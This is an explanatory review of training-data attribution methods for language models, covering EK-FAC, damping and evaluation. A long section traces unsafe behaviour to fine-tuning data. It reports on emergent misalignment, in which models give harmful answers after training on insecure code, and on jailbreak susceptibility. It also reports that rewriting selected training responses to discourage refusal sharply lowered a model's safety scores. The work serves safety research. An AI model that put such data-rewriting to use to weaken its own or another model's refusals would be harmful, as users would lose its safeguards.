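This test takes two training runs per set of filtered data, and the whole project used 1,730 GPU-hours. Each version of the models was trained only once, so chance differences between runs may have affected which queries passed the filter. The rankings also relied on both the correct and the incorrect sentence. Ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough for two of the patterns, and an investigator may not have a suitable incorrect sentence.

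Quirke and colleagues provide a set of invented facts for testing attribution on models that are too large to retrain many times. A developer can fine-tune a model on these facts and check whether the attribution method finds the sentences that state each one. This requires only one training run, but invented facts stand out from ordinary text, so the sentences that state them may be easier to find than the sources of a natural behaviour.

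### K-FAC with and without the eigenvalue correction

Sindlinger and colleagues used plain K-FAC because the eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve the results. Across the four grammatical patterns, an average of 56.1% of the top ten sentences had the pattern when ranked with EK-FAC, compared with 55.9% with K-FAC. The two methods also ranked the sentences almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.97. But in tests by Hong and colleagues, dropping the correction accounted for up to 46% of the lost accuracy.

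Damping probably explains much of the difference. Suppose the true curvature in some direction is 0.001 and K-FAC estimates it as 0.01. Without damping, the influence formula multiplies that direction by 100 instead of 1,000, so its contribution is a tenth of what it should be. With a damping constant of 0.1, it multiplies by 9.1 instead of 9.9, an error of 8%. Hong and colleagues used no damping and ignored only directions with curvature below 0.0001, so nothing reduced errors like this one. Sindlinger and colleagues used damping constants of 0.01 and 0.1.

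The two teams also used different measures. The LDS reflects the scores of all the examples, while the other test counts only how many of the top ten have a certain property. Two rankings can therefore pick different sentences and still do equally well on that test. For example, when Sindlinger and colleagues scored 16 query pairs per pattern with low-rank compressed queries, as Grosse and colleagues had done, the resulting rankings correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with their other K-FAC rankings, but the share of correct sentences in the top ten was still within six percentage points of the best method.

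Neither team varied the damping enough to test this explanation. If it is right, someone who only needs a ranking and uses ordinary damping can often skip the correction, which saves a pass over the data to compute per-example gradients. The correction is more likely to be worthwhile for predicting the size of an effect, or when there is very little damping.

### Models too large to retrain

Measuring the LDS for a large pretrained model is impractical, because even one run on each of 100 random halves of the data would take as much computation as 50 pretraining runs. The largest models that these studies pretrained and retrained have a few hundred million parameters. The fine-tuning tests include models of up to 2 billion parameters with many retraining runs and up to 7 billion with a single comparison, so evidence about larger models is indirect.

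Attribution scores can be checked indirectly by seeing whether the top results make sense. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and 2.5 billion tokens of their pretraining data. The documents ranked most influential for factual questions often contained the answers. For simple mathematics questions, the top documents usually did not contain the answers but showed how to solve similar problems, for example with a formula or code.

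*Under the Influence* reports that documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases. Without retraining, nobody can tell whether EK-FAC missed the supporting documents in the other cases or the model learned those facts elsewhere. The second explanation is plausible, because a small model got 400 facts right without the relevant sentences.

Researchers also compare methods with one another. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 documents with EK-FAC and with BM25, a keyword search. For OLMo 2 1B, the two rankings shared an average of 11% of their top 100 documents, about 100 times what chance would give. The overlap was only 1% when they used gradients without the curvature matrix. EK-FAC took about an hour on 16 GPUs per query, so they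 suggest using BM25 to find candidates and EK-FAC to rank them.

Agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right. A keyword search doesn't use the model, so its overlap with EK-FAC may only mean that both give high scores to documents on the same topic. Likewise, the one-bit gradient store's results on models of up to 32 billion parameters show that it agrees with EK-FAC, not that it agrees with retraining.

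Attribution methods that are accurate on small models may be less accurate on larger ones. In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, the predictions of existing methods correlated at least weakly with retraining for a small image classifier, but were no better than guessing for a fine-tuned Gemma 2B. The two tasks were very different, so model size may not explain the gap.

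## Tracing unsafe behaviour to training data

When a language model starts giving harmful answers after fine-tuning, the training examples that made it unsafe may not look harmful. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as code with security holes, can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Even ordinary instruction data can make a model easier to *jailbreak*, or trick into answering requests it should refuse. To find the examples responsible, an investigator has to decide what to score, which examples to include, how to rank them and how to test the ranking.

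### Scoring an answer or a trait

The simplest query is the log-probability of one harmful answer. But the scores reflect every feature of the answer, not only its harmfulness. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, asked a misaligned model how to get revenge. The model recommended buying a weapon, but it also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and food among the highest themes in the training data.

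Comparing several answers reduces this problem. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another model rate them from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). They weighted each answer's gradient by its rating minus the average for that question. If two answers are rated 8 and 2, the average is 5 and the weights are 3 and −3. Anything the answers share, such as being in English, then largely cancels out.

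Kowal and colleagues instead score a concept. They take a direction v in the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". For an input x with activations a(x, θ), the query becomes

f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

The gradient of f then goes into the usual influence formula, with EK-FAC as before. For the revenge question, the top themes were now oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

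The tests used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and four datasets (medical advice, opinions, code and maths solutions), each half harmless and half bad. After the top-ranked examples were removed and the models retrained, a language model rated how evil the retrained models were. Concept scores worked better than ordinary influence scores on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on everything.

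### Which examples to score

Many fine-tuning datasets are small enough to score in full, so the investigator can skip the keyword filter that Grosse and colleagues used. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Its method, SimpleLoRIF, simplifies the LoRIF gradient store and keeps only 64 numbers per layer. It also covers only the last four blocks of the network, so the backward pass can stop early.

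SimpleLoRIF leaves out the curvature correction because Reddy and colleagues only needed a ranking, but the correction can change the ranking. Suppose two parameters have curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the query's gradient is (1, 1), and two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Their plain inner products with the query are 1 and 0.5, but dividing by the curvature gives 1 and 50, which reverses the order. Reddy and colleagues chose the number of blocks using a maths benchmark, which does not show how well the shortcuts work for safety.

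The cause may also lie outside the fine-tuning data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning that causes misalignment strengthens internal features related to deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas. Artificially strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. A search of a million pretraining documents for the sources of these features found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning may therefore bring out something the model learned in pretraining, which a search of the fine-tuning data alone would miss.

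### What gradient similarity measures

Reddy and colleagues first checked whether gradients connect insecure code to the harmful answers it leads to. They used two models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They scored those examples and 6,000 similar examples of secure code by how closely their gradients matched those of the model's own harmful answers. The table gives the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

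| Model | After fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.604 | 0.552 | 0.247 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.865 | 0.431 | 0.832 |

The connection is clear for Mistral but weak for Qwen. When the Qwen model scored the code against Mistral's harmful answers, secure code scored higher about three times in four. Some of the effect may also come from familiarity, since the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones.

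Gradients can also match because two answers have the same format. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) rewrote five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as True/False, a letter from A to D, or structured data, and compared the gradients of 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets. Gradients are noisier in some datasets than in others, so the paper divided the average cosine similarity between two datasets by √(c₁c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the average similarities within each dataset. If c₁ is 0.2 and c₂ is 0.05, a measured similarity of 0.04 becomes 0.4.

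After this correction, similarity was about 0.4 between datasets with the same format but different tasks, and about zero between datasets with the same task but different kinds of format. The pattern held across eight models from four families. Kim and colleagues also examined the training data that LESS, a gradient-based selection method, had picked for a multiple-choice test. Answers consisting of a letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the full pool.

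These figures probably overstate the problem for harmful answers written in prose. When the whole answer is "B", its gradient can reflect little besides the format, while a paragraph of dangerous advice contains much more. Still, an investigator who uses gradient similarity should check whether the top-ranked examples merely share the query's format. Subtracting the score for a safe answer of the same format and length also helps.

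### Cheaper ways to rank examples

Kowal and colleagues show that two methods that need less computation are rough approximations of their concept score. Replacing the curvature matrix and the terms that link parameters to activations with the identity matrix makes the score depend on how much more strongly a training answer expresses the trait than the model's own answer to the same prompt. Also leaving out the model's own answer gives v · a(z), the strength of the trait in the training example z. This *vector filter* took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the concept score, not counting the time to fit EK-FAC. It did well when the bad training data resembled the behaviour, but sometimes failed completely on wrong maths solutions, which do not look evil.

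Simple methods also do well at finding harmful examples hidden in harmless data. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary chats. They then made the task harder by adding safe refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the average precision for Llama 3.2 1B, where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one:

| Method | Ordinary chats | With safe refusals added |
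|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |

The attribution methods often flagged the refusals, which cover the same topics as the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. Gradient methods can do better on planted data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly perfect precision using gradients with respect to the model's internal representations instead of its weights.

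Finding harmful examples is not the same as finding influential ones, so a fairer test is to remove the flagged examples and retrain. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. They removed half of the data with each method and measured how often the retrained model gave misaligned answers:

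| How they chose the examples to remove | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Probe (a classifier on activations) | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the small difference between EK-FAC and random removal could be chance.

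Paulo and colleagues got the opposite result when all the training data was bad career advice. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest EK-FAC scores and retraining lowered this to 40%, and removing the lowest 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% or the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made almost no difference. They averaged each experiment over 12 training runs, so these differences are fairly reliable.

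The two results are compatible. A judge can easily tell bad advice from good but has little basis for ranking thousands of examples that are all bad. Influence scores can help with that ranking, but they depend on the model. When Paulo and colleagues filtered the data with scores from a different model, the effect was usually smaller.

### Removing the flagged data

Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF to make a safer version of Tulu 3, which they call SafeTulu. Their query was a set of 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset. They ranked all the training examples with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, removed the 20% whose gradients best matched the unsafe answers, and fine-tuned four other models on the rest. The table shows how often a jailbreak succeeded when an attacker added an optimised string of text to a harmful request, averaged over three training runs:

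| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Model judge's 20% removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu also reduced the success of a conversational attack by 3 to 7 percentage points, and the models' other abilities stayed about the same. The results don't include attack rates from before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the lost safety the filter restored. But they are good evidence that the 188,000 removed examples, as a group, made the models easier to attack.

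These results are much weaker evidence about individual examples. SimpleLoRIF removed about 40% of two subsets made for safety training, including some refusals. When Reddy and colleagues removed 40% of the whole dataset, the attack rate for Llama 3.2 1B rose to 39.0%, slightly above the rate with no filtering, possibly because the filter had removed too many examples that teach the model to refuse. The filter also often removed maths examples containing Python error messages, but Reddy and colleagues call such patterns "suggestive rather than established". Removing only those maths examples and retraining would test whether they contribute to unsafe behaviour.

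Filtering the training data hardly changes some behaviours. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven broad behaviours, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the top 10% or 25% of examples as ranked by EK-FAC, probes, a model judge and other methods. Except for refusals, this rarely worked better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less.

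The behaviours also appeared when Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, though some were weaker and refusals did not increase. They suspect that the model had already learned most of these behaviours as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any chat data brings the persona out. If so, no small set of fine-tuning examples is responsible, and a better ranking would not find one.

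### Rewriting the flagged data

An investigator can also keep the flagged prompts and change the responses. Luo and colleagues did this with the examples that EK-FAC had linked to abstention, replacing their responses with statements that the question could not be answered. The table shows how often OLMo 2 7B declined unanswerable questions after they rewrote 2.5% of its training data:

| Rewritten examples | Questions declined |
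|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Random | 50.2% |
| Highest EK-FAC scores | 59.7% |
| Lowest EK-FAC scores | 63.3% |

On a smaller OLMo model, EK-FAC chose better examples to rewrite than TRAK, gradient similarity or a probe.

Luo and colleagues used the same approach to change how the model handled harmful requests. When they rewrote the top-ranked responses to discourage refusal, the model's score on HarmBench, a safety test, fell from 84.1% to 41.6%. Rewriting random examples lowered it to 63.1%, and deleting the top-ranked ones lowered it only to 82.5%. The ranking mattered less on another test, WildJailbreak, where rewriting random examples reduced safety nearly as much. Rewriting the top-ranked responses to encourage refusal made the model safer on most tests, but its score on XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals, fell from 51.6% to 25.2%.

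These results show that EK-FAC can find prompts where a new response has a large effect, but not that the original responses caused the behaviour, because the rewritten responses teach the model something that was not in the data before. Rewriting is therefore more useful for repairing a model than for finding the cause of its behaviour.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

An investigator with a ranked list might make any of four claims about the examples at the top. Each approximation affects them differently:

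| Claim | Approximate curvature or projection | Candidate filtering | Retraining run that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| These examples resemble the behaviour | Little harm, if someone checks the examples | Little harm | None needed |
| Removing them would weaken it | Can rank the wrong examples highest | Can leave out more important ones | Remove them, and compare with removing random examples |
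| They caused it | Can give both false leads and misses | Can hide another cause | Remove them, then add them to data that does not produce the behaviour |
| Nothing else in the data did | Can hide other causes | Rules the claim out without further tests | Train without them, then train with them and different surrounding data |

It is easiest to show that training examples resemble the unsafe output, because the investigator can read the examples and recompute their gradients without compression. The main risk is that they match only in format or topic. For example, training on a refusal can make the model safer even if the refusal has the same format and topic as a harmful answer.

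If retraining without the chosen examples has the predicted effect, the claim about removal holds even if the scores used to choose them contain errors. A comparison with random removal is essential, because without it EK-FAC's result in Rosser and Lee's test with financial advice would have looked much better than it was. Several runs with different seeds are necessary when the expected effect is only a few percentage points.

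Causation is harder to show. If either of two groups of examples is enough to make a model unsafe, removing only one leaves it unsafe, just as removing one of two copies of a document may have no effect. Adding each group separately to clean data would reveal both. In a similar test, Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked examples to the coding data, which had not increased refusals by itself, and the model began to refuse. A removal run meant to explain one particular model should also keep that model's starting parameters and data order.

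The claim that nothing else in the data contributed is the hardest to support. A filtered search leaves most of the data unscored, and even a low score does not rule an example out. If the behaviour disappears when the model trains without the flagged examples, the remaining data cannot produce it alone. The remaining data might still be necessary, so the investigator also has to train on the flagged examples combined with different data. In SafeTulu the behaviour did not disappear, since attacks on the three small models still succeeded 30 to 41% of the time. Fine-tuning experiments also cannot exclude a contribution from pretraining.

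### Using scores to choose what to test

Approximate scores are most useful for deciding which retraining runs to do. An investigator who divides a dataset into 100 groups and retrains three times without each one needs 300 runs, plus controls. If the scores place the responsible group in the top five, 15 runs are enough. A bad ranking wastes some runs, but it doesn't lead to a false conclusion, because the investigator relies on the retrained models rather than the scores.

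Scoring also usually takes less time and money than retraining. In Rosser and Lee's project, retraining took more of both than all the attribution methods, even though they used only 1% of the original fine-tuning dataset and trained a small set of added weights.

Because no method is best in every case, it makes sense to test the top examples from a model judge, a probe and a gradient method, along with some lower-ranked groups to check whether the ranking predicts their effect on behaviour. Paulo and colleagues, for example, sorted their bad-advice data into ten groups by influence and trained on each group alone. Training on the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower.

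Testing many groups makes it more likely that one will seem important by chance, so any promising result needs to be repeated with new seeds. If no removal reduces the behaviour, the method may have missed the cause, or the behaviour may come from the whole dataset or from pretraining. Planting examples with a known effect and checking whether the method finds them can help tell these explanations apart.
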